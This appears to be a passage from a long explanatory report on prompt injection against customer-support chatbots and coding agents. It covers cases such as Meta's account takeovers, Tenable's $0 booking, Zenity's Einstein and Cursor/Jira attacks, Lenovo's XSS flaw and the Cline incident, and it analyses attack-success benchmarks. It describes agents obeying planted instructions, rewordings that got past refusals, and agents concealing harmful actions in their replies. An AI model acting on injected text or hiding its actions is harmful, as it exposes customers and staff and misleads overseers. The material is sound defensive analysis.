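Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) shows the fix in a few lines of code. In the unsafe version, the function that changes a recovery address takes only the account and the new address. The safe version also takes the identity of the person asking, and stops if that person doesn't own the account. This identity comes from the login session, not the chat, so no message can alter it. According to the article, a more capable model in the same position would have handed over the same accounts.

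This is the right design for a customer who is logged in, such as Dana asking the shop to change her delivery address. It doesn't quite solve Meta's problem, because people who can't log in have no session to take an identity from. Meta plans to send links only to the address already on the account, which helps people who have forgotten a password but not those who have also lost access to that mailbox. They need another kind of proof, and The Decoder reports The CyberSec Guru's claim that attackers had also fooled Instagram's automated selfie check. In these cases a company has to choose between turning away some real owners and letting in some thieves, whether or not it uses AI.

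Stack Overflow argues that a human could have made the difference, because a support worker who saw a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email would have sensed that something was wrong. It adds that companies had relied on this kind of judgement without ever writing it into software. The observation is useful but slightly overrates support workers, since callers talked Workday's employees into giving them access in 2025. Still, a human is slower and may become suspicious after the tenth similar request, while Meta advertised that its assistant typically responded in under five seconds. Spread evenly over the six weeks, the 20,225 takeovers would be about 450 a day.

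In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) expects that Meta has blocked this particular tactic, but argues that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this application. He is right about any system in which the model's judgement is the last barrier. With a working address check, though, the most a persuasive stranger could do with this function is send the real owner an unwanted reset email. Willison's position is narrower and easier to defend. He advises against connecting a support bot in a way that lets a single conversation take over an account.

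### Prices and refunds

The same kind of gap can cost the company money. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a December 2025 test in which the security company built and attacked its own travel-booking agent. The agent could create, look up and edit reservations. Tenable gave it restrictive instructions and filled its records with invented customers and card numbers.

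Tenable had chosen a lookup tool that returned one reservation at a time, to keep customers from seeing other people's reservations. But when the testers asked for three reservation numbers, the agent called the tool three times and showed them the card details for all three. Tenable was surprised to get several records from a single-record tool. A more basic fault is that nothing checked whose reservation it was, so even one lookup could expose another customer's card number.

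The testers then used prompt injection to make the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent needed the edit tool so that customers could change their dates or number of guests, but the tool could change any field in the record, including the price. Tenable advises companies to limit an agent's edits to particular fields, even if that means splitting up their data. A booking system could also calculate the price itself at payment. The correct prices for extras were already in the agent's reference material, so it didn't need to write them.

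Tenable designed the agent it attacked, so the test shows that such a fault is easy to introduce but doesn't measure how common it is among companies. Tenable also sells a product for finding such risks. A real travel agency could reverse a $0 booking until departure, but after that it would still owe the hotel.

A chatbot can also offer an absurdly low price without changing any record. The Reuters report describes how someone tricked a Chevrolet dealership's bot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. If a bot has only agreed to a price in conversation, staff can still refuse to hand over the car. But if it can write the price into the order, and other software charges the card and ships the goods, the company may not notice the sale until it checks its accounts.

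Refunds are the most obvious target at a shop, but no well-documented theft has used prompt injection to obtain one, and the evidence so far comes from benchmarks. The opportunities are growing. According to Stack Overflow, Meta launched a Business Agent in the same week it disabled the recovery tool. The agent closes sales, takes payments and connects to systems such as Shopify and Zendesk. The article warns that when an agent can access payments and customer records, the same kind of failure could send a refund to the wrong party or an order to the wrong address, though neither has been documented.

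A shop can usually absorb one bad refund. It is worse for a customer when a refund she is owed goes to someone else's account, because the shop's records will show that it has paid her.

### Rerouting customers' messages

In August 2025, Zenity demonstrated an attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant that changed customers' contact details. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of the demonstrations, describes how an outsider could use a public web form to create support cases containing malicious instructions in a company's Salesforce system. When a sales representative later asked Einstein about open cases, the assistant followed those instructions and replaced the email address on every contact record with one the attacker had chosen. Messages meant for customers would then pass through the attacker's mail server.

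Only companies that had enabled a particular ready-made action were exposed. Zenity found hundreds of suitable web forms through searches, but these were possible entry points, not necessarily vulnerable assistants. The summary reports no real victims. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on a fix. It declined to give a date and closed the report. More than 90 days had passed by the time of the demonstration.

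The leaks from Salesforce's later Agentforce product each relied on the agent itself being able to send data out. Here the assistant only changes an address, and the company's own staff and billing software then send the data there, one message at a time, until someone corrects the address. A list of trusted web addresses would not stop this, and neither would requiring a human to confirm the agent's emails, since the agent doesn't write these messages.

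If an attacker changed all 50,000 addresses at Dana's shop at once, customers would soon ask why they had stopped hearing from the shop. A change to Dana's address alone would be much harder to notice. The attacker would receive the messages about her order and could reply from the new address, which would match the shop's record if staff checked it.

This also limits the remedy for Meta's problem. Comparing an address with the one on file is a strong check only while outsiders can't change the one on file. If a shop lets its chatbot edit contact details in response to a ticket, and its password system relies on those details, an attacker can change the address and then request a valid password reset. Each step would pass the checks in the software that carried it out. A shop therefore has to treat the email field as part of the login, although most staff probably think of it as contact information.

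### Tickets, notes and messages

Changes to the tickets themselves can also harm customers, though they seem minor by comparison. In the Jira, Supabase and ServiceNow demonstrations, researchers used an agent's ability to write in tickets to get data out, but an attacker might also want the change for its own sake. For example, a seller on an online marketplace would benefit if a chatbot closed every complaint about its kettles. The marketplace could reopen the tickets in seconds once it knew, but closed tickets leave the queue that staff look at. Dana might miss the deadline for returning the kettle before anyone discovered why she had had no reply.

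False internal notes can do more damage because staff and software rely on them. If the chatbot writes notes based on what customers tell it, a customer could falsely claim in a ticket that a manager has agreed to a refund, and the chatbot could copy the claim into a note. The refund software could then check the note as designed and pay the refund. The shop can avoid this by keeping approvals in a separate field that only a logged-in manager can set.

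Messages sent in the company's name are the only changes that nobody can undo. Examples include De Ceukelaire's phishing email from a support chatbot and the scam message that the flaw at Bunq made possible. Email standards that detect forged senders don't help, because the sender is real. A customer who believes such a message and pays a thief loses the money and then has to argue with the company about getting it back. The company can send a correction, but it will come from the same address as the false message.

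## Can a support ticket harm staff and other systems?

A support ticket can also harm the employees who open it and systems that the support desk doesn't run. Staff read tickets in a web browser, and companies copy some tickets into engineers' work queues, where AI agents with access to code or databases may read them. An outsider who files a ticket may therefore reach people and software that customers don't normally deal with.

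### An employee opens the chat

One message to Lena, Lenovo's customer service chatbot, could expose a support employee's login session, according to Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025). Lena was using OpenAI's GPT-4 when researchers at the technology news site tested it.

The researchers got Lena to include web page code in its answer to a product question, and Lenovo's server saved the answer in the chat history. If the visitor then asked for a human, the support employee's browser loaded the history and ran the code, which sent the employee's session cookie to an outside server. A session cookie is data that keeps someone logged in, so anyone who steals it may be able to use the account without a password.

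According to Cybernews, an attacker could then have entered the support platform as that employee and read other customers' current chats, and possibly their past ones. The code could also have changed what the employee saw or opened a fake login page. The researchers thought an attacker might also have been able to run commands on Lenovo's computers, but they didn't try this, and it would be a much bigger step than running code in a browser.

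Lenovo confirmed and fixed the flaw. Its statement in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) thanked the researchers for letting the company do so "without putting our customers at risk". The statement doesn't mention Lenovo's support staff, whose sessions were exposed. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* says it is unclear whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

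The prompt injection only put the code into Lena's answer. The damage came from cross-site scripting, a web flaw much older than language-model chatbots such as Lena. It occurs when a site displays an outsider's text in a way that makes the browser run it as code. The standard remedy is to encode the text before displaying it. Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages, such as angle brackets, with codes that the browser shows as ordinary characters. The employee's browser would then have shown odd-looking text in the chat instead of running the code.

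*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, recommends this encoding for text that a model has written. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check its output before passing it on. Encoding works however the attacker phrases the message, so it would have prevented Lenovo's chatbot, Lena, from exposing a session in this way even if every injection had succeeded.

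Web developers have had decades to learn not to trust what visitors type, but they forget that a visitor can largely dictate a chatbot's answer, perhaps because it looks like the company's own text. Escape, which sells security testing, found the same flaw in two unrelated companies' customer chats within weeks. In both, the injected code would run in the browser of whoever read the transcript next. CX Today's *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports* describes a similar finding by Cybernews at Yellow.ai, a chatbot supplier, where a support agent's session was also at risk. Yellow.ai replied that its production environment has different security settings.

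### From the support desk to the engineers

Suppose Dana writes to the shop again, this time because the payment page keeps crashing. The support worker can't fix that, so the complaint goes to the engineers, who use a separate system such as Jira.

With Zendesk's Jira integration, the employee can create a Jira issue from the ticket and copy in its subject and latest comment. According to Zendesk, the issue's "reporter" is by default the Jira user whose email address matches the customer's, or the signed-in employee if there is no match. A shop's customers will rarely have accounts in its Jira, so Dana's text appears in the engineers' queue under a colleague's name.

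The integration adds a label to the issue showing that support escalated the ticket, and the issue links back to the original ticket. An engineer can look up where the text came from, but the label applies to the whole issue and doesn't show which sentences are Dana's.

In this process an employee opens the ticket before copying it, but Zapier's *Jira Software Cloud + Zendesk integrations* offers a ready-made automation that creates a Jira issue for each new Zendesk ticket with no employee involved. In the other direction, when an engineer sends a public comment from Jira to the linked ticket, the customer receives it by email.

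### A customer's message in a programmer's editor

On 1 August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity published a demonstration of what can happen when a coding agent reads such an issue. In the attack Zenity Labs describes, a stranger emails a company's Zendesk support address, the company's software copies the message into Jira, and a programmer asks Cursor, the coding agent, to help with the resulting issue. Cursor reads the stranger's text while it has access to the company's code and perhaps to other files on the programmer's computer. Simakov's two tests start with the text already in Jira.

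The first test targeted secrets stored with the code. Cursor refused the first version of the ticket, citing good security practice. After Simakov reworded it, Cursor found a login token and sent it out.

For the second test, Simakov put dummy keys for Amazon's cloud in a folder outside the project. A setting meant to protect files outside the project was on, but it didn't stop Cursor from reading them. Cursor refused several times before one version of the ticket got it to find the keys and prepare to send them to an external website. Simakov had switched off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor uses tools without asking, so Cursor stopped to ask for approval and the keys never left the computer.

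This attack required a programmer to ask Cursor about the ticket with auto-run on. Zenity therefore exaggerates when it calls the attack "0click", as does The Decoder when it says the attack worked without any user action. Still, neither condition is unusual. Programmers connect Cursor to Jira so they can ask about tickets, and Zenity says auto-run is common because approving every tool call is exhausting.

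Cursor's makers replied on 30 June 2025, three days after Zenity reported the problem. They called it "a known issue" and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content and to block Cursor's access to sensitive files, but they announced no fix. The advice is sensible, but programmers have little reason to distrust their own company's Jira. Strangers may be able to write there through a connection that someone in the support department set up years earlier.

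Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, called the demonstration a classic lethal trifecta. Snyk Labs (2025) describes the same three conditions and reports that Snyk's own free scanner for dangerous combinations of tools would have missed this one. The scanner checked only the MCP servers that users had installed, but Cursor's ability to read files and contact websites was built in. Snyk has since extended the scanner. A company that lists only the connections it has added to an agent could also underestimate what the agent can do.

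### Starting the agent automatically

Newer Jira features can start a coding agent without a programmer asking for it. Atlassian's *Assign work directly to Cursor in Jira* announces that teams can assign work to a Cursor cloud agent, and that rules can assign certain tasks automatically. Atlassian's *Connect any coding agent to your system of record* announces the same for GitHub Copilot and Claude, which a rule can start when a new work item (an issue) appears. If another rule turns every support email into a work item, a stranger's message could start a coding agent before any employee has read it.

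GitHub's Copilot integration with Jira left preview in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Copilot reads a work item's title, description, labels and comments, according to GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Jira*. Only people with write access to the code may start it manually, but a company can also have it start automatically when an item reaches a certain status. The access rule keeps strangers from starting the agent directly, though it doesn't restrict who writes the description.

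An agent in the cloud can't read the files on a programmer's laptop, so it could not have reached the dummy keys in Simakov's second test. Copilot also submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a programmer can review. But GitHub warns that the agent adds context from Jira to the pull request, which anyone can see if the code is public. If the shop publishes its code, Dana's complaint could end up online even without an attack.

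### Bug reports from strangers

Public software projects have long accepted bug reports from anyone, usually as GitHub issues. These reports closely resemble support tickets, and they show what happens when an agent that can run commands reads them.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a proprietary assistant that finds and fixes bugs described in GitHub issues. The IBM Research team ran the tests in 2025 on an isolated copy of the system. When an error report in an issue didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct, so an outsider could influence the proposed fix by inventing an error. The testers also used a malicious issue to take control of the container in which the assistant ran. From there, they could reach storage that held copies of other projects' code.

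The assistant started work only after a programmer had tagged the issue, and its developers regarded the tag as "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues object that GitHub issues can contain text that is hidden on the displayed page but still reaches the agent. The programmer may therefore approve different text from what the agent reads. Even when all the text is visible, a programmer who tags a bug report is agreeing to a fix for that bug, and hardly to any other instructions in the report.

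Cline, which makes a coding agent, had a security incident in February 2026, two months after it set up Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run commands while analysing it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the sorting job had few rights of its own but shared temporary storage with the job that produced nightly releases. An attacker who took over the sorting job could use that storage to get into the release job and reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

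Security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until he went public on 9 February. It removed the sorting job within 30 minutes, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the credential that was still valid to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed the agent OpenClaw on users' computers. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Cline says it contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed users' data.

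*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which may be more than the number of machines. Its title also presents the cause as settled, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that the intruder "reportedly" used prompt injection. Cline's account establishes that an issue could have exposed the credential and that someone later misused it, but it doesn't document the theft itself.

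Cline concluded that its setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", or the ability to run commands. It abandoned the AI sorting and said that any future version would be read-only. Customers who had never seen the issue tracker received software they hadn't asked for. That software was harmless, but the intruder could have chosen something harmful.

### The deleted table

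*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a developer asked the AI agent Cursor to implement the fix described in a ticket on Linear, an issue tracker similar to Jira. Cursor loaded a skill, a file of reusable instructions that the team kept for handling tickets. The skill contained an instruction to delete a table of insurance claims from the production database, and Cursor followed it.

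Migdal's company, Eve Security, staged this as a controlled demonstration. The destructive instruction was in the skill file, so the test doesn't show that a customer could have deleted the table by filing a ticket, though the title might give that impression. The test is relevant to a support desk because the agent had both a ticket and permission to delete a production table.

Migdal thinks calling this a bad prompt or prompt injection "and moving on" misses what matters. The agent trusted the skill as much as the developer's own request, and it already had the database credentials. Nothing between the agent and the database checked whether deleting a table made sense for the task. A programmer's editor doesn't normally have standing permission to change live data. Connecting one to a production database removes that separation, and the database cannot distinguish between a person, a script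 and a model using a valid service account.

The argument about permissions is sound, though a skill file written by an attacker would still count as prompt injection. Migdal recommends a security platform that checks each operation before it reaches the database, but as a security vendor has a commercial interest in that advice. Cheaper precautions are to have someone review skill files as they would code, and to give the agent a database login that can't delete tables.

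### Losing track of who wrote the text

In all these cases, a system trusted text because of where it had just come from. Lenovo's support platform displayed an answer from Lenovo's chatbot, although a visitor had dictated part of it. In the path to Cursor, Zendesk accepts a stranger's email, Jira accepts an issue from Zendesk, and Cursor accepts a task from the programmer. Each step seems reasonable to the people who set it up, but Cursor ends up with no indication that the text came from a stranger. In the Linear demonstration, the agent trusted a file because it came from the team's collection. ServiceNow's agents similarly lose track of where text came from when one delegates a task to another.

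*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do and why, treats indirect injection as a problem of tracking where information came from and what it influenced. The survey recommends that systems separate trusted intentions from untrusted content and use that distinction to block unsafe tool calls. For Dana's crash report, this would mean marking her text as written by a customer when it arrives and keeping the mark through Zendesk, Jira and Cursor. All three companies would have to support the mark, and it would have to survive when an agent summarizes her report.

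Zendesk's escalation label does part of this, and an agent such as Copilot receives it along with the other labels. Less information about a comment's origin is kept when text passes from the agent back to Zendesk. If a company uses the recommended setup, Zendesk attributes every comment and field change that the integration makes to one dedicated user with administrator rights. A comment that a coding agent wrote after reading Dana's ticket could therefore appear in Zendesk as if an administrator had written it.

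A record of who wrote or approved something also has to be hard to forge. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. Two thirds of the 2,281 examples they found were notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents, such as claims on a task or instructions for the next agent. In ten projects, 47 such notes recorded that someone had approved a change or bypassed a check. Anyone who can comment can write a note in the same format.

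## How often do attacks succeed, and are they happening outside tests?

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed in a given test. Published rates range from about 0.01% to over 80%, partly because models differ and partly because testers choose different attacks and define "attempt" and "success" differently. A rate is of little use to a shop that doesn't know those choices.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

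In a public competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 AI models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names and offered $40,000 in prizes. The competition used the 41 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues built for testing agents. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta.

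Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scenarios in which the agent called tools, as a support chatbot does, had the highest rate at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Attacks worked at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 13 of them against Opus 4.5.

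These percentages count every message a participant tried, including experiments. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict, and they asked in only 67,634 cases. Counting only those cases as attempts would raise the overall rate to 12.8%. The lower rate, which counts every message, is the better guide for a shop because each of an attacker's experiments would arrive as another ticket.

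#### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. A language model then graded the agent's final reply, and the attack failed if the reply revealed it. Dziemian and colleagues added the second check because people usually read only the final reply. Many products also show a log of tool calls, but few users will read a long one.

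Concealment matters a good deal for the staff assistant, because a supervisor who asks about cracked lids and gets a sensible summary has no reason to suspect that the assistant also changed a customer's address. With the customer chatbot, the person reading the reply may be the attacker, in which case the reply doesn't need to hide the attack.

The headline rate leaves out attacks that caused the harmful action but failed to conceal it, so a shop should count those too. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those attacks also passed the concealment check. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in 1% to 3% of attempts, and fewer than half of those attacks passed the concealment check.

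#### Why the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn, because the participants had advantages that few outsiders have. They read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action the agent had to take and with which inputs. They could also see the agent's response and try again at once. Someone attacking Dana's shop would have to guess which tools the staff assistant has and what an employee will ask it.

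The bound applies only to the kinds of attack the competition allowed. Participants couldn't send a follow-up message after seeing the reply, which anyone in a live chat can do, and the rates leave out attacks that met every criterion except concealment. The rates also don't measure how many people attack real systems, as the researchers point out.

### Rates for newer models

Newer models have replaced the ones tested in the competition. The latest came out in November 2026 and are presented in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Results for the models just before them are a better guide to current attack success rates than the competition results.

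In OpenAI's October 2026 tests of GPT-6 Sol, 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Two months earlier, the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were about 0.05% and 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If OpenAI kept its tests the same, the success rate fell by about four-fifths for direct attacks but only about a quarter for indirect ones. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

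OpenAI's direct and indirect tests use different attacks, so the 287-fold difference in their results is not an exact measure of how much more dangerous a ticket is than a chat message. Still, a company that worries mainly about attacks from strangers using the chat window is probably neglecting the staff assistant.

OpenAI's direct attacks try to override higher-priority instructions, but a customer who invents a manager's approval isn't asking the model to ignore instructions. The 0.01% figure may therefore be little help in estimating how often such a lie would work.

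OpenAI's rates for indirect attacks are higher than the 0.5% that Claude Opus 4.5 achieved a year earlier, but the tests were different and OpenAI has been looking for stronger attacks, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that models have got worse. For the direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks by practising against other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had already "saturated" commonly used robustness tests. They did so well that the tests could no longer reveal much about remaining weaknesses, so a rate near zero on an old test is weak evidence of safety.

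Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan. This is better evidence than a developer's own test, because a developer that builds the model and also writes the attacks can easily miss the same weakness both times. But TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures describe the test environments and aren't the probability of a breach in a working product, and the same applies to this benchmark.

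The setting can matter more than the choice of model. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards.

Even the perfect score doesn't rule out a low success rate. If each attempt independently had a 1.5% chance of success, all 200 would still fail in about one in 20 such tests.

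### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker usually needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so there is about a 39% chance that at least one succeeds.

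| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (direct attacks, GPT-6 Sol) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% (competition, Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 2.87% (indirect attacks, GPT-6 Sol) | 25% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 8.5% (competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |

An attacker with a script can easily submit a thousand tickets. One person used other companies' support forms to bombard Brian Krebs with thousands of ticket notices. A support desk might notice a thousand strange tickets from one sender, but an attacker could also send them from many addresses over several months.

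#### Why real attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 don't fit this assumption. With a 17.8% chance of a breach on one attempt, the formula predicts a chance above 78% by the eighth. According to VentureBeat, the rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1% after 200 attempts with them.

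The likely reason is that some targets are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible. Suppose one chatbot in five obeys every injection and the other four obey none. A single attempt against a randomly chosen chatbot has a 20% chance of success. A thousand attempts against that same chatbot still have only a 20% chance of succeeding at least once, because any chatbot that resists the first attempt will resist the rest. Whenever targets differ in this way, putting their average success rate into the formula overstates the average risk from repeated attempts.

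The competition had the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios should have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Uneven effort probably accounts for some of the difference, but a few scenarios also seem to have been much weaker than average and many much stronger.

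This is only mildly reassuring for a shop, because it has one particular chatbot and doesn't know whether it is one of the weak ones. If it is, the risk is higher than the table suggests.

But attackers also learn, which raises the risk. For most of the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the models didn't become harder to beat as people kept trying. For several models, the success rate jumped somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have found an effective approach then and reused it. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

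An attack that has worked once is much more likely to succeed than a new one. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. The 0.5% in the table therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who already has such a text. Finding the first one is the hard part, and an attacker can do that on his own copy of a product without sending the shop any tickets.

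### Tests built around customer service

In the Arena, the attacker wanted the agent to harm its user. But many people attacking a shop's chatbot would be customers who want money they aren't owed, and a few tests cover such customers.

In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 scripts in which customers try to get unauthorised benefits, covering ten kinds of service. Zhang sent them to five models and assessed only the first reply. Two separate runs of a language model scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it gave in, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack.

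Attacks succeeded most often against airline support, at about 56%, followed by hotel front desks at 28%. The rates for the shopping hotline, the bank and the car dealer were between 13% and 17%, while those for the healthcare portal and the second-hand marketplace were below 7%. After adjusting for the type of service and the scorer, the rate was 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 did much worse than the older GPT-4o, so a company can't assume that upgrading its model will help with this kind of customer.

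The agents in this test had no tools, so a reply granting a refund could embarrass the shop but moved no money. The test averaged only ten scripts per type of service, so a different set could change the ranking of airlines and hotels. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did the scoring and were also among the models scored, though they largely agreed on which kinds of attack worked best.

A bigger problem is that Zhang's study has no comparison group of customers who simply ask. Some of the agents might have granted the same requests without an attack.

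#### Customers who simply ask

An earlier experiment at IBM Research did include such customers. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) gave agents a company's rules and working tools in a simulated airline and shop. In conversations of up to 30 turns, a second language model played a customer who wanted something the rules forbade. The researchers ran 20 airline cases and 30 retail cases, four times each.

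The main airline tests used GPT-4o, so the rates are history by now, but the comparison between methods is still useful:

- A simulated customer who had studied the airline's rules and planned the conversation got the forbidden action in 70% of runs.
- A standard prompt injection succeeded in 47.5%.
- A customer who asked without any trickery succeeded in 42.5%.

In 80 runs per method, the injection worked 38 times and the plain request 34 times. The agent's main problem was that it often failed to enforce its rules even against plain requests, so a company that reported only the injection result would wrongly suggest that injection was to blame. The planned conversations had a real advantage, but it came from knowing the policy, which many airlines publish.

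The retail agents had a simpler job. They had to verify the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive, and they had a tool for it. The planned attack succeeded in only 2.5% of retail runs against GPT-4o, but in 31.7% against the open model Qwen2.5. The two sets of cases differ in other ways, but the result suggests that agents follow one clear rule, with a tool to check it, more reliably than a long policy with exceptions.

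The independence formula is wrong here too. With a 70% chance of success per run, it gives a 99% chance of at least one success in four runs. The researchers observed 85%, because the attack never worked in three of the 20 airline cases.

#### Telecom and customer service agents in 2026

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in simulated copies of business software, including telecom and customer service systems. A program then checked the state of the simulated system to see whether the harmful change or leak had happened, which is stronger evidence than a judgement of the agent's reply.

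In the telecom tests, the success rate of indirect attacks ranged from 12.8% against GPT-5.5 to 63.4% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For direct attacks, which come from the user, it ranged from 23.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the customer service tests, indirect attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 75.1% against Gemini 3 Pro. Direct attacks succeeded 27.6% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 40.3% against Gemini 3 Pro.

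These rates look alarming next to the Arena's 0.5% to 8.5%, but the benchmark includes only attacks that had already succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.1. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to beat that agent. The rates therefore measure how often an attack that worked on one agent also works on another.

Dziemian and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of selection. When they reran a selection of successful attacks, the success rate rose about fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing the telecom rates by five would be too crude because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, but an untested attack would surely succeed less often than the telecom attacks did.

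The indirect attacks also include text hidden in tool descriptions and skill files, which a customer can't write to. Across all 14 fields that Chen and colleagues covered, attacks placed only in ordinary content, such as emails and reviews, succeeded 19.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22.2% against GPT-5.4, 26.7% against Gemini 3 Pro and 28.4% against GPT-5.2. These rates are more realistic for a hostile ticket than the overall figures, though they are still for proven attacks.

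The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time when it ran on OpenAI's agent toolkit and 35.6% of the time when it ran inside OpenClaw. A shop that looks up the success rate by model name alone may therefore get the wrong figure.

Unlike the airline agents, these agents nearly always refused when told directly to take the harmful action, so the success rates reflect the attacks rather than the agents' general carelessness.

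Chen and colleagues also found that agents on two of the toolkits, OpenAI's and Google's, frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their reply. Zhang's test scored replies, so it couldn't have detected this. A support manager who read only the transcripts couldn't detect it either, and would conclude that the chatbot had resisted the attack.

### Attacks outside tests

All these rates measure what happens once somebody attacks. To estimate its losses, a shop would also need to know how often people attack, and there is far less evidence on that.

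Some text on the public web certainly tries to steer AI agents. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for hidden messages. Even if every message they found were hostile, except projects' notes to their own agents, that would be about one in every 190,000 items. The search would have missed instructions written in plain view, and the figure can't be applied to support tickets because GitHub isn't a support desk. The figure would also include any attempts that failed.

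Confirmed harm to support systems is rarer still. The takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant had thousands of victims, but Willison hardly counts it as prompt injection. In the Cline incident, an intruder reportedly injected a prompt through a bug report, which is close to a support ticket. Researchers demonstrated the leaks from Salesforce, Microsoft and the other ticket and CRM systems, with no known victims.

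Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average cost of a breach from prompt injection. If the figure is right, some companies have traced expensive breaches to this cause. But an average doesn't show how many companies did so, or whether any of the breaches began with a customer's message. The article's example of prompt injection is EchoLeak, which security researchers found.

One plausible reason for the small number of cases is that thieves had easier methods than prompt injection, which may take hundreds of attempts. In 2025 they used stolen access tokens to take data from hundreds of companies, and they talked employees into letting them in over the phone, which can work on the first call. Prompt injection could become more common as companies give their chatbots more access and attackers share prompts that work, much as people on Telegram shared the method for taking over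 Instagram accounts.

#### What disclosures can't reveal about frequency

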